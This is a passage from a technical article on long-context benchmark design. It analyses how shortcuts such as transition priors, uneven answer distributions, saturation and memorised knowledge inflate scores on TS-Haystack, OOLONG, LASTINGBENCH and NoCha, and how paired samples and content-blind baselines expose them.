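| Sleep | 9 hours | 68% | 73% | 45% | 20% | 89% |
| Accelerometer | 100 seconds | 7% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 93% |
| Accelerometer | 15 minutes | 7% | 14% | 27% | 10% | 97% |
| Accelerometer | 1 hour | 8% | 12% | 27% | 10% | 90% |
| Accelerometer | 2 hours | 17% | 10% | 21% | 10% | 97% |

The two single-pass models beat ARTS on the sleep data at every length, even though ARTS is better at most of the benchmark's tasks. They lose this advantage on the accelerometer data, where they score close to chance.

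Zumarraga and colleagues hypothesize that the single-pass models learn from training how common each label is and which labels tend to follow which, and answer "without per-segment perception". GPT-5.4, which does the reasoning in ARTS, had no such training. The researchers leave experiments that would destabilize these priors to future work.

The comparison between sleep and accelerometer data is weak evidence for this, because the datasets differ in much more than their transitions. The sleep data has only five possible stages, which often last for minutes, whereas the accelerometer data has ten possible activities and the inserted bouts last only seconds. A model that relies on the signal rather than on predictable transitions could therefore do well on the sleep data and fail on the accelerometer data.

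Comparing ARTS with the single-pass models doesn't isolate the effect of the priors either. A model trained on the benchmark learns the question wording and answer format as well as the usual transitions. ARTS is also limited by its classifier, which labels only 75% of 30-second sleep windows correctly. One wrong label just before the named stage puts a false predecessor into the timeline. If a correct answer requires correct labels for the windows just before and after the transition, and errors are independent, ARTS would have both labels right only 56% of the time, which is in the range of its scores.

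The other sleep tasks provide better evidence, because they use the same kind of recording and the same trained models. Asked whether a named stage occurred at all, Flamingo scored 46%, 53% and 47% at the three lengths tested, and ITFormer did no better. Guessing would score 50%. Asked when a named stage occurred, both models were right at most 6% of the time, no better than placing an interval of the right width at random. A model that can't tell whether deep sleep occurred is unlikely to be able to find it and identify the stage before it. A model that knows only the usual transitions would produce this combination of scores. Flamingo's Antecedent score also barely changes between 15 minutes and nine hours, as expected if the model hardly used the recording.

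Flamingo shows a similar pattern on the Ordering task, where it must judge whether one state came before another. It scored 71–76% on sleep data and 77–83% on heart-rhythm data, both of which keep their natural order. It scored 46–52% on the accelerometer and household-power data, where the generator orders the states at random. Part of the difference could come from an imbalance between "yes" and "no" answers in the natural recordings rather than from predictable transitions.

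All this makes the hypothesis likely for sleep, but transitions may not explain the whole score. The single-pass models scored 68–75%, above the 57–62% estimated from the 16 women. TS-Haystack's sleepers may have more predictable transitions, or predictable stages may appear more often in its questions. The models may also use other information in the signal, such as how restless the night was.

The remaining two datasets fit the hypothesis less well. On heart rhythms, the single-pass models that could process every length scored 52–66% and ARTS scored 52–59%, so training gave them little or no advantage. On household power, ChatTime scored 47%, 61% and 48% at the three lengths it could process, although the needles are inserted and chance is at most 25%. ChatTime also located named appliances in these recordings 40–51% of the time, well above chance. It was evidently using the signal, so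 a high Antecedent score alone doesn't show that a model is guessing.

### Ways to make the neighbour uninformative

Where insertion is possible, random pairing removes the transition prior, because cycling is then as likely to follow sport as to follow walking. Zumarraga and colleagues have tried only two controls for transitions, random pairs for Antecedent and random order for Ordering.

Random pairing creates a new shortcut in the Antecedent task. The construction inserts two bouts, preferably into a quiet background, and the question names the second. A model that detects both can answer with the other one without working out which came first. The low accelerometer scores suggest that the tested models couldn't exploit this, but a better model might. Inserting a third activity after the named one would force the model to determine the order.

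Natural recordings need different controls, and the simplest is to score rare transitions separately. In the invented table, the most common predecessor is the correct answer to 70 questions and the wrong answer to the other 30. A model that relies entirely on transitions gets the 70 right and the 30 wrong, while one that uses the signal should do about equally well on both groups. This control requires no new recordings because it only divides the existing test questions. Training on rare transitions alone would be a mistake, however, because the model would learn to predict them.

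A designer can also balance the predecessors, so that each possible answer to a given question is correct equally often. In the invented table, that means keeping 20 questions per answer for light sleep and five per answer for each of deep sleep and REM. The content-blind score falls from 70% to 50%, but the designer has to discard 40 of the 100 questions. Real sleep data would require discarding a larger share. Only about one in a hundred of the women's transitions into N3 came from a stage other than N2, and some of those may be labelling errors, so the designer might have to stop asking what came before N3.

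Balancing only the test set shows whether a model relies on the natural transitions. If designers also balance the training set, those transitions no longer help the model during training, so the test measures what it can learn without them.

The easiest control is to report a transition-only baseline beside the scores. The designer finds the most common predecessor of each state in the training labels, then scores those guesses on the test questions. TS-Haystack instead gives chance as 20%, which is one divided by the number of different correct answers and assumes that all five stages are equally likely. That figure is slightly too low even for a guesser who knows nothing about sleep, because a stage can't immediately precede itself, which leaves only four possible answers. If the transition-only baseline were 73%, Flamingo's score would be no evidence of retrieval, while a baseline of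 57% would leave some 16 points that transitions don't explain.

Using knowledge of transitions is legitimate in some settings. Yetton and colleagues recommend that software for labelling sleep stages use the preceding stages, but warn that this context is not enough by itself. A doctor would want such software to combine the usual transitions with the recorded signal. In a retrieval benchmark, the same knowledge is a shortcut when a model uses it instead of the signal.

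### Evidence already dispersed in real documents

Text benchmarks can also avoid insertion by asking about evidence that the author scattered through the original document. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *WILDTRACE*, a benchmark of 481 tasks about 214 technical incident reports and literary works in English and Chinese. They chose lesser-known stories so that models would be less likely to answer from memory.

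One task, based on a literary source of about 950,000 tokens, requires the model to compare two characters who seem guilty because messages never arrived. Jack Tanerton appears to have defied a refusal to let him sail, but his aunt had burned the letter that refused him permission. Mamie Lee returns with a child and cannot prove she is married until her husband comes back with the certificate. Jack's evidence is about 9% of the way through the text and Mamie's is at 80–82%. All of it belongs to the original story, so the model cannot locate it by looking for signs of inserted text.

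To build such tasks, Chen and colleagues first split the document into overlapping windows and use language models to help extract events, people and relations, each tied to its place in the text. They link these records into a graph, keeping a link only if the text supports it. Then they search the graph for seven kinds of evidence trail, such as several causes of one outcome or a chain of events that would have ended differently if one event had changed. They write a question and a marking scheme only after they find a supported trail.

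Natural text also has a transition prior. A reader of many accident reports can guess that an inspector missed a warning, and a reader of Victorian fiction can guess that a relative hid a letter. Chen and colleagues therefore gave strong models the candidate questions without the document and rejected the 38% for which a model recovered the core of the answer.

They also tried to prevent models from inferring the whole trail from one part of it, as a model can infer a sleep stage from the one next to it. They removed each clue in turn to check that the answer became uncertain, and supplied each clue alone to check that it wasn't enough to determine the answer. After these and other checks, including human review, 481 of 3,506 candidates remained.

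The tested models receive the full document and the question. Three other language models grade each answer against the marking scheme and can award partial credit. On a sample of 60 answers, their average grades correlated at about 0.85 with those of two human experts. Among 18 systems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 75.3%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 at 72.6% and GPT-5.5 at 71.0%. The systems did best on questions that required finding something that met several scattered conditions, averaging 70%, and averaged 49% on questions about what would have happened otherwise.

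These scores have no published baseline. Chen and colleagues used the test without the document to select tasks, but they do not report a score for the final 481 under that condition. When a task passed the test, the models had missed the core of the answer, but they might still have earned partial credit with a plausible guess about, for example, a missed inspection. A model that remembers more of the sources might earn more. Running all 18 systems without the documents would supply the baseline.

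Designers who use natural evidence also give up control over length, whereas with an inserted needle they can ask the same question in a short text and a long one. On questions about the order of events, the six best systems averaged 82% in documents of up to 128,000 tokens, 46% between 512,000 and 724,000, and 70% between 724,000 and a million. Each average covers only 8 to 15 questions, and the documents differ at each length, so the dip may reflect a few hard questions. The closest equivalent to a short version of the same test would be to give models only the passages that contain the clues. Chen and colleagues do this to confirm that each task is answerable, but they don't publish the scores, which would help separate the difficulty of a question from the difficulty of finding its evidence.

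## Answer distributions and chance baselines

A model that has learned the usual order of sleep stages can beat uniform guessing without using the recording. An uneven answer distribution makes this even easier, because the model only has to favor common answers. A score's margin above chance therefore depends on which kind of guessing the designer counts as chance.

### Three content-blind baselines

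Uniform guessing picks each of the $K$ possible answers equally often and scores $1/K$. A majority baseline always gives the commonest answer. A question-only baseline reads the question and gives the answer that is most often correct for that question. If $P(q)$ is the share of samples that ask question $q$, and $P(y)$ is the share whose correct answer is $y$, the three scores are always in this order:

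$$\frac{1}{K}\;\le\;\max_y P(y)\;\le\;\sum_q P(q)\,\max_y P(y \mid q).$$

The transition-only guess for Antecedent questions is a question-only baseline, since the question names the state whose predecessor the model must give.

The three can be far apart. Suppose a benchmark has 200 yes/no questions about daily activity:

| Question | Answer is "yes" | Answer is "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person sit? | 90 | 10 |
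| Did the person cycle? | 20 | 80 |
| Total | 110 | 90 |

Uniform guessing scores 50%, and always answering "yes" scores 55%. Answering "yes" about sitting and "no" about cycling, without reading the context, scores 85%. Balancing the total numbers of "yes" and "no" answers wouldn't remove this shortcut. If 80 out of 100 answers about sitting are "yes" and 80 out of 100 about cycling are "no", the totals are equal, but this question-only baseline still scores 80%. The designer has to balance "yes" and "no" answers within each question.

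TS-Haystack's Existence task, which uses accelerometer data, seems to keep the activity's name from hinting at the answer. This holds if the generator chooses at random both among the activities it inserted and among those it left out. The single-pass models scored 44–58% on this task, about what guessing would give.

Zumarraga and colleagues use $1/K$ as chance for all tasks with discrete answers, not just Antecedent, and count $K$ separately for each task and length. They argue that a model that scores at or below this figure hasn't learned to use the signal. That is reasonable, but scoring above it doesn't prove that a model has.

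Rare answers also affect the stated chance, $1/K$. For State Query on the heart recordings, the stated chance is 33%, 25%, 14% and 25% at the four lengths, which means that three, four, seven and four different rhythms occurred as correct answers. A rhythm that is the answer to only one of 150 questions lowers $1/K$ as much as one that is the answer to 50 of them. Flamingo scored 90–97% at all four lengths, with no sign that the questions were harder at the length where the stated chance was 14%.

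In counting tasks, an even distribution of answers can keep models from beating chance by guessing the most common answer. In the accelerometer data, where the answers run from one to five, the single-pass models stayed near chance. In the natural sleep recordings, ITFormer and Flamingo scored about 50% at 15 minutes and 33% at one hour, against a stated chance of 14% and 6%. Many 15-minute windows probably contain the named stage only once, so "one" would be a good guess.

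### Saturation

The longer a recording, the more likely it is that any given event occurs in it. If an event occurs in a share $p$ of short windows, and the windows are independent, it occurs at least once in $n$ windows with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

TS-Haystack's sleep data includes labels for arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, mostly related to breathing. About 25% of 100-second windows contain an arousal of a given kind. If windows were independent, the chance of at least one would be 92% in 15 minutes and more than 99.99% in an hour. These estimates are too high because arousals cluster and some people have few of them, but about 96% of people still have the two most common kinds at some point in the night. As recordings get longer, the answer to "Did it happen?" becomes "yes" nearly every time, which is called saturation.

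Zumarraga and colleagues drop the affected tasks from their natural recordings:

| Recording | Existence | Anomaly Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Dropped at 9 hours | Asked only at 100 seconds and 15 minutes |
| Heart | Dropped at 2 hours | Dropped at 1 and 2 hours |
| Accelerometer and household power | Asked at every length | Asked at every length |

A designer could try to keep the task by choosing recordings with the answer "no", but few whole-night recordings have that answer. Of the 994 sleepers, 90.8% went through all five stages, so only about 14 people in a test set of 150 would have missed a stage. Every "no" answer would come from those 14 nights, and a model could learn to recognize whatever else they had in common. Asking when something happened avoids the problem, because the time is uncertain even if the event is sure to occur.

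Insertion avoids saturation as long as the designer can find a background without the target, which gets harder as the window grows. The fridge-freezers in the household data switch on about 20 times a day, so hardly any 24-hour backgrounds can be without a fridge-freezer running at some point. A question about a fridge in a recording that long would be either impossible to build or nearly always have the answer "yes".

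### Chance for time intervals

A guess at a time interval needs a different calculation. TS-Haystack requires an intersection over union (IoU, the overlap as a share of the total time covered) of at least 0.25. Suppose the guess and the true interval both have width $w$ and their centres are a distance $d$ apart. They overlap for $w-d$ and together cover $w+d$, so the guess is correct when

$$\frac{w-d}{w+d} \ge \frac14 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d \le 0.6\,w.$$

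The centre of the guess can be up to $0.6w$ too early or too late. In a window of length $W$, a guess placed at random therefore succeeds with a probability of about

$$\frac{1.2\,w}{W}.$$

For a 10-second needle, the chance score is 12% in a 100-second recording and 0.17% in a two-hour one, so scores on such a task fall with length partly because the chance baseline falls.

The formula assumes that the guesser knows the needle's width, which is realistic for the accelerometer data. Zumarraga and colleagues trim those needles to a fixed width for each task and length, so a model can learn from the training answers how long its answer should be. The fixed width could also be a cue in the signal, because natural bouts vary in length.

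A guesser who knows the needle's width can do better than the formula suggests by giving a longer interval. A guess of width $v$, between $w$ and $4w$, is correct whenever $d \le 0.3(v+w)$. The best choice is $v = 4w$, which succeeds whenever the needle is inside the guess. Chance is then about $3w/W$, 2.5 times the published baseline. On accelerometer Localization at 100 seconds, the stated chance of 8% implies a needle of about 7 seconds. A blind guess of 27 seconds would be right about 20% of the time, so the 11–12% that ITFormer and Flamingo scored is no evidence that they located anything.

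If the true interval fills at least a quarter of the recording, answering with the whole recording is always correct. In the household-power data, the median dishwasher cycle lasts 85 minutes, so when a question about a two-hour recording mentions a dishwasher, the whole recording is very likely to be an acceptable answer. The same answer works on some Comparison questions. When two or three short bouts divide a recording, the longest period without the activity usually fills at least a quarter of it, counting the stretches before the first bout and after the last. If a quarter of the questions ask for that period, a guesser could score about 25% by answering only those, with the whole recording. The single-pass models scored 13–23% on accelerometer Comparison.

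Guessing wide intervals without looking at the signal might score 30–45% on household-power Localization, compared with the stated chance of 12–18%. This makes ChatTime's 40–51% a little less impressive. ChatTime probably did use the signal, because it was trained to reproduce the true times, which would do little to encourage wide intervals. Flamingo and ChatTS were trained on the same answers and scored only 19–33%.

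### State Query and the commonest answer

In the sleep data, the State Query task is to identify which stage the person was in during a particular arousal. The last column of the table gives GPT-5.4's score when it answered from the true labels.

| Recording | Length | ITFormer | Flamingo | ARTS | Stated chance | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | 15 minutes | 40% | 49% | 58% | 20% | 84% |
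| Sleep | 1 hour | 42% | 43% | 62% | 20% | 95% |
| Sleep | 2 hours | 45% | 49% | 37% | 20% | 94% |
| Sleep | 9 hours | 42% | 50% | 36% | 20% | 92% |
| Household power | 2 hours | 74% | 75% | 39% | 20% | 90% |
| Household power | 9 hours | 84% | 85% | 27% | 25% | 69% |
| Household power | 24 hours | 35% | 58% | 17% | 33% | 99% |

ITFormer's sleep scores are about twice the stated chance level. But sleep stage N2 fills 43.1% of the recorded time, so a model that always answered "N2" would score about the same as ITFormer if arousals were spread evenly over the recording. Zumarraga and colleagues don't make this comparison, although it would support their hypothesis about learned label frequencies.

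The 43.1% only approximates the right baseline, which is the share of questions whose answer is N2. Arousals happen during sleep, and N2 makes up 53% of sleep time. Arousals may also be more frequent in some stages. Even so, neither ITFormer nor Flamingo clearly beats always answering N2 at any recording length. ARTS does at 15 minutes and one hour, but in longer recordings it scores below 43%, though still well above the stated chance level.

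The household-power scores at nine hours are stranger, because Flamingo beat GPT-5.4 by 16 points although GPT-5.4 had the true labels. With 150 questions, a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. A very common answer would explain it, and the similar scores of ITFormer and Flamingo suggest that this answer is correct about 85% of the time. It could plausibly be the fridge-freezer, which runs often. Several appliances can also run at once, and training would teach a model which one the generator treats as the background state, whereas GPT-5.4 would have to guess. The oracle score comes from one model that has the labels but wasn't trained on the benchmark's answer distribution, so a trained model can exceed it.

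### Anomaly Localization and the answer "no"

The table gives Anomaly Localization scores on accelerometer data, with two systems' scores on ordinary Localization for comparison:

| Length | ChatTS | ITFormer | Flamingo | ARTS | Stated chance | Flamingo, Localization | ARTS, Localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 43% | 45% | 50% | 38% | 4% | 12% | 41% |
| 15 minutes | Out of memory | 40% | 42% | 29% | 1% | 1% | 51% |
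| 1 hour | Out of memory | 41% | 46% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 51% |
| 2 hours | Out of memory | 46% | 48% | 21% | 0% | 0% | 55% |

At two hours, Flamingo never located an activity named in the question, yet it scored 48% when asked to find an anomaly without being told what to look for. The scoring rule accounts for this, because it marks a sample correct without checking any times if both the model's answer and the correct answer begin with "no". The baseline gives no credit for these samples because it includes only guesses of time intervals.

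A model that always answers "no" gets a score equal to the share of samples without an anomaly. Zumarraga and colleagues don't state that share, but it can be estimated from their chance figures. At 100 seconds, chance is 8% for Localization, where every sample has an interval, and 4% for Anomaly Localization. If the needles are equally wide in both tasks, about half of the anomaly samples must have no anomaly, though the share could be anywhere from 40% to 59% because both figures are rounded. The relevant baseline is therefore about 50%, and no single-pass model beat it.

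Results on the heart recordings support this reading, although Zumarraga and colleagues don't offer it. On those recordings, ITFormer scored 0% on Anomaly Localization at every length and Flamingo scored at most 2%, probably because nearly every sample contained an anomaly and answering "no" earned no credit.

The rule also distorts the ranking. ARTS is the only system that can locate activities in long accelerometer recordings, but it scores lowest on Anomaly Localization, probably because its false alarms keep it from answering "no". Separate scores for samples with and without an anomaly would show this.

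At two hours, Flamingo averaged 27.9% over the ten accelerometer tasks, 7.6 points above the average stated chance. Anomaly Localization contributes 4.8 of those points and State Query another 1.9. The other eight tasks together contribute only 0.9 points, which is almost no evidence that Flamingo found short events in a long recording.

### A baseline for questions of many types

A benchmark whose questions have many different kinds of answer can't use one value of $K$. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025), in *OOLONG*, built such a benchmark. In its synthetic half, a model receives a long list of short texts, such as text messages or reviews, each with a date and a user ID. To answer a question like "How many messages are spam?", it has to classify every item and add up the results. The random baseline follows a different rule for each type of answer:

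| The question asks for | The baseline answers with | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| One of several options, such as a label or a month | A random valid option | Exact match |
| A number | The number of items divided by the number of labels | Partial credit |
| A date or a user | A random one from the text | Exact match |

Bertsch and colleagues calculate the expected score of this procedure over the whole dataset. They also draw a new label distribution for each list, so that a model can't rely on a fixed proportion, such as half of all reviews being positive.

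The rule for numbers is more sensible than picking a number at random, because an even split is a good first guess. But partial credit makes this part of the baseline depend heavily on length. A numerical answer $\hat{y}$ earns

$$0.75^{\,|y-\hat{y}|},$$

so being off by one earns 75% and being off by ten earns 6%. A text of 8,000 tokens holds about 130 text messages. If 45% of them are spam, guessing half is off by six or seven and earns about 15%. At 128,000 tokens there are about 2,100 messages, and the same guess is off by more than 100 and earns nothing.

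The same problem affects real models. A model whose count is off by 1% of the messages scores about 68% on the shorter text and less than 1% on the longer one, even though it classifies messages equally well in both. Some of the decline in scores with length on these questions therefore comes from the scoring rule.

For multiple-choice questions, the random-choice baseline can be too low. One type of question asks whether one label is more common than another, less common or equally common, and random choice scores 33%. Exact ties are rare in a long list, so always answering "more common" should score nearly 50%. This is a mild form of saturation, in which one option becomes less likely to be correct as the text grows.

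Models can also score below the baseline when they leave questions unanswered, because the baseline always answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell below random at 256,000 tokens, where it ran out of room for reasoning on 64% of the questions and returned no answer. At that length, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5 has the higher overall score, which doesn't reflect GPT-5.2's higher accuracy on the questions it attempted.

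### Answers known from training

All of these baselines assume a guesser who knows only the benchmark's own regularities. A language model can also answer some questions without the context, using facts about the world learned in training. This knowledge differs from model to model, so no single chance figure can account for it.

*LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on existing question-answering datasets without giving them the documents. GPT-4o gave the exact answer to 41% of the questions in HotpotQA, which normally require combining facts from several documents, and Qwen2.5-7B answered 26%. On MuSiQue, whose questions depend more tightly on their documents, the two scored 27% and 9%. Fang and colleagues take these scores as signs that the models memorized the datasets. General knowledge and lucky guesses would also produce correct answers, and any of the three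 undermines a benchmark that is supposed to test reading.

The prior can make a large difference to comparisons between models. With the documents, GPT-4o scored 69% on HotpotQA and Qwen2.5-7B scored 60%. Suppose a model gets the answer from the text in a share $r$ of cases and otherwise does as well as it would without the text, scoring $b$. Its accuracy is then $A = r + (1-r)\,b$, so

$$r = \frac{A-b}{1-b}.$$

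This gives 47% for GPT-4o and 46% for Qwen2.5-7B. By this rough estimate, nearly all of GPT-4o's 9-point lead came from its prior knowledge.

As a remedy, Fang and colleagues change the facts in the documents. They first flag a question if a model answers it without the documents, fails when the question is reworded, or gives the original answer to a question with a contradictory meaning. The test with reworded questions will also flag some questions that are just hard. A reasoning model then helps find the passages that contain the evidence, and a model rewrites those passages to support a different answer, for instance by replacing Dubai with Mars. This rewriting changed between 61% and 81% of the entries in the four datasets they used.

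When HotpotQA was rewritten, GPT-4o's score fell from 69% to 45% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 60% to 41%. The new scores are close to the estimates of $r$, as expected if the rewriting mainly removes the prior. But for all nine models with the necessary scores, the score on the rewritten version was 2 to 12 points below the formula's estimate, so the rewriting may also make the questions harder in some other way.

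One likely reason is that models resist statements they know to be false. Fang and colleagues also asked for a random alternative answer and rewrote the evidence to match, without selecting for a strong contradiction. Averaged over ten models, this lowered HotpotQA scores from 60% to 45%, compared with 41% for the counterfactual version. Random replacement produced about three quarters of the counterfactual version's drop. Fang and colleagues prefer the counterfactual version because it is harder, but part of the extra difficulty may come from testing whether a model will accept an absurd claim. LV-Eval's word replacements had the same side effect. A designer who wants to test retrieval would do better to choose a plausible answer that the model has no reason to expect.

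On MuSiQue, the rewriting raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 23% to 33% but lowered GPT-4o's from 51% to 39%. Removing a prior shouldn't raise a score, so some of the rewritten passages probably state the answer more clearly than the originals. The change in score therefore isn't an exact measure of the prior, and designers need to check that the new evidence is about as easy to find and understand as the old.

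## Paired positive and negative samples

Pairing reduces the score a model can get by guessing, whereas a content-blind baseline only estimates how much of a score guessing could explain. The designer builds two nearly identical samples, one where the queried fact holds and one where it doesn't, and gives credit only when a model answers both correctly. In the diary example, one copy of the diary could have a run immediately after a walk, and the other could have the run immediately before it. The question is the same for both, so the correct answer is "yes" for one copy and "no" for the other.

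Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which both answers are correct. It can separate models that ordinary scoring treats as equal:

| How the model answers | Single answers right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Always "yes" | 50% | 0% |
| "Yes" at random 80% of the time | 50% | 16% |
| A fair coin flip each time | 50% | 25% |
| Knows 60% of the pairs, says "no" to the rest | 80% | 60% |
| Right 80% of the time, with independent errors | 80% | 64% |
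| Knows 60% of the pairs, flips a coin for the rest | 80% | 70% |

A guesser who can't tell the two members of a pair apart and says "yes" with probability $p$ gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%. Learning which answer is more common for each question doesn't help when both members share a question. In the unpaired example with an uneven answer prior, always answering "yes" about sitting and "no" about cycling scored 85%, but it would score 0% on these pairs.

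The last three rows have the same ordinary accuracy and differ in how their errors fall. If a model is right on a share $a_1$ of the "yes" samples and $a_0$ of the "no" samples, its pair accuracy $A$ lies between

$$a_1 + a_0 - 1 \;\le\; A \;\le\; \min(a_1, a_0).$$

A model that gives the same answer whenever it is unsure never gets both members of a pair wrong, so it ends up at the lower limit.

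Paired samples are older than long-context testing. In 2020, Matt Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which people who know a dataset well make small edits to its test examples that usually change the correct answer. A model gets credit for a set only if it answers every version correctly.

### Two claims about one novel

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai et al., 2024) tests whether models understand whole novels. Its benchmark, NoCha, has 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books averaging 127,000 tokens. All but four of the books came out in 2023 or 2024, so models were unlikely to know them from training. The researchers recruited 23 people who had already read such books, so they did not have to pay anyone to read one. Each reader wrote a true claim about an event or character and a false claim about the same thing, so that confirming one meant rejecting the other.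 Other readers of the same books checked 152 of the claims and agreed with the label on 148.

Each model received the full book and one claim at a time. The third column of numbers below is the product of the first two, which is the pair accuracy expected if errors were independent. The last column is derived from the published counts, assuming every reply was "true" or "false".

| Model | True claims right | False claims right | Pairs expected | Pairs right | Same answer to both claims |
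|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 55.8% | 42% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 82.2% | 64.7% | 53.2% | 49.4% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.3% | 83.5% | 46.2% | 41.0% | 57% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.2% | 78.8% | 45.1% | 40.2% | 56% |

GPT-4o judged about three quarters of the single claims correctly, but it got both claims right in only a little over half of the pairs. All four models did worse on pairs than they would have if their errors on the two claims were independent, and they got both claims wrong only 2–4% of the time. In nearly all the pairs they failed, they gave the same answer to both claims, even though the claims contradict each other. In one published example, a model's response to the true claim identified a mystery novel's hints about how the first victim dies, but its response to the false claim said there were none.

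A model can find the evidence and still give the same answer to both claims in a pair. The prompt told models to answer "false" if any part of a claim was false, and some applied this instruction very strictly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim about a benevolent ghost because the book shows the ghost being kind but never calls her benevolent. A model this strict will fail many pairs even if it has understood the plot.

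One experiment shows how misleading single-claim scores can be. When GPT-4o received only the five passages that the search formula BM25 ranked highest, it correctly judged 90% of the false claims and 34% of the true ones. The average of 62% looks clearly better than guessing, but its pair accuracy was 28%. A model that could judge both claims correctly in 28% of the pairs and called every other claim false would get almost the same two scores (64% and 28%).

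Some of the claims resemble an ordinary needle test because one or two sentences of the book are enough to show whether they are true. The closed models (those available only through their developers) averaged 59.8% on pairs of such claims. Karpinska and colleagues compare this with near-perfect scores on the original needle test, and suggest that needles may be easier to find because they don't belong to the surrounding text. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which counts a pair as correct only if the model judges both claims correctly. A score of 59.8% on pairs corresponds to roughly 77–80% on single claims.

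Newer models did better. *CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reported that by February 2025 OpenAI's o1-preview led with 67.4%. That August, *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reported that models had "largely conquered" NoCha's public subset. The public pairs are about out-of-copyright classics, so models may have answered them partly from memory. Yu and colleagues expect the same to happen with the recent novels as they enter training data. Pairing doesn't prevent this, because a model that remembers the plot can judge both claims without reading the book.

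### One question about two haystacks

Both NoCha claims refer to the same book, so nothing about the book can favour one answer. Designers of synthetic benchmarks can instead keep the question and change the haystack. This makes the question useless for guessing, but it allows the insertion cue back in. Suppose the question is whether a recording contains cycling, and a program answers "yes" whenever it detects an insertion:

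| "Yes" sample | "No" sample | The program's answers | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling inserted | Nothing inserted | "Yes", "no" | 100% |
| Cycling inserted | Walking inserted | "Yes", "yes" | 0% |

In the first design, pair accuracy is perfect for a program that can't recognize cycling. The second design defeats the program, but a low score there doesn't reveal whether a model was looking for insertions or just failed to recognize the activity. To find out, a designer can cross the two factors:

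| | Nothing inserted | Something inserted |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling present | A natural recording that includes cycling | Cycling from elsewhere |
| Cycling absent | A natural recording without cycling | Another activity from elsewhere |

Let $y_{ti}$ be the share of "yes" answers in a cell, where $t$ is 1 if the target is present and $i$ is 1 if the sample contains an insertion. The effect of each factor is then the average change it causes:

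$$E_{\text{target}} = \tfrac12\big[(y_{11}-y_{01})+(y_{10}-y_{00})\big],$$

$$E_{\text{insertion}} = \tfrac12\big[(y_{11}-y_{10})+(y_{01}-y_{00})\big].$$

A perfect reader has a target effect of 100 points and an insertion effect of zero. The insertion detector has the reverse, and a model that always gives the same answer has zero for both.

Most models would fall somewhere in between. For example, a model might answer "yes" for 90% of the recordings with inserted cycling, 60% with natural cycling, 50% with another inserted activity and 20% with no cycling or insertion. Its target effect would be 40 points and its insertion effect 30. Its accuracy would be 85% on a benchmark that used only recordings with inserted cycling and untouched recordings without cycling, compared with 70% across all four cells.

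Pairs of natural recordings, one with a bike ride and one without, are the hardest to build. Removing the ride from a recording would itself be an edit, so the two recordings can't be minimal pairs. A designer can match them by wearer and time of day, but they will still differ in other ways. Natural pairs are the only option for signals that insertion destroys, such as sleep stages.

### How TS-Haystack builds its "no" answers

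For the Existence task on accelerometer data, Zumarraga and colleagues also insert activities into the "no" samples, drawn from the same regime as the queried activity. The background must not contain the queried activity, because the correct answer would then be "yes".

For the heart recordings, the generator fills the left-hand column by selecting natural windows in which the queried rhythm is present or absent. TS-Haystack therefore covers all four cells, but not for any one signal. Comparing the two columns would mix the effect of insertion with every difference between a wrist sensor and an ECG.

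The same-regime rule needs an exception for questions about the oven in the household-power data. The oven is the only appliance in the cooking regime, so when the answer to "Was the oven used?" is "no", there is no other cooking appliance to insert into the recording.

Zumarraga and colleagues score each sample separately. They could make pairs from their existing accelerometer recordings by asking two questions about each, one about an inserted activity and one about an activity left out. Both questions would have the same seams and distractors. Scoring the pairs would also help explain why single-pass models score about 50% on this task, since a model that always says "yes" would answer both questions correctly in 0% of pairs, and one that flips a coin would do so in 25%.

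### Allowing the answer "none"

The original needle test has only positive samples, because the needle is always there. *One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025) adds negative samples in ONERULER, a version of RULER in 26 languages. The haystack is a book with an inserted sentence that gives a "magic number" for some word. The model is told to give the number, or to answer "none" if no such number exists.

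In the simplest task the number always exists, so the added sentence doesn't change the correct answer, but it still lowered accuracy by 32% at 128,000 tokens. Kim and colleagues label this comparison both as an average over all models and as the result of OpenAI's o3-mini in English, so the drop may not be typical. But they report that a large share of errors across the benchmark came from models answering that an existing needle was missing. They compare the effect to SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading-comprehension dataset that became harder when its designers added unanswerable questions.

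Without the option to answer "none", a model can return the only candidate it finds, however low its confidence, because the test guarantees that a number exists. The near-perfect scores on the usual test therefore depend partly on this guarantee. A drop in scores on positive samples alone could also mean that the model answers "none" too often, just as some models favor "false" in NoCha. A model that always answered "none" would fail every positive sample and pass every negative one.

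ONERULER includes negative samples that a model can't identify by counting insertions. In one task, the book contains four sentences that each give a magic number for a different word, and the question asks about one of those words. In another, the book also contains four such sentences, but none has the queried word. Kim and colleagues score the two tasks separately, but a designer could pair them by keeping the book and the four sentences the same and changing only the word in the question.

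### Two documents that differ in one invented fact

Paired samples can also use questions that don't have yes/no answers. In *Encode Once, Answer Many*, Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026) use pairs to test CLIK, a system that turns a document into a small set of extra weights for a language model. The model can then answer questions about the document without having the text in its input. To check that the answers come from the document, they make two copies of a passage, replace the same fact in each copy with a different invented value, such as a made-up name, and ask the same question about both.

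All rows below use Qwen3-4B, a small open model. SHINE and Doc-to-LoRA are earlier systems of the same type as CLIK. The last column is the square of the first.

| How the model gets the document | Single answers right | Both copies right | Expected with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Reads the text | 93.8% | 88.6% | 88.0% |
| CLIK | 72.5% | 56.3% | 52.6% |
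| SHINE | 53.2% | 34.9% | 28.3% |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 43.2% | 22.8% | 18.7% |

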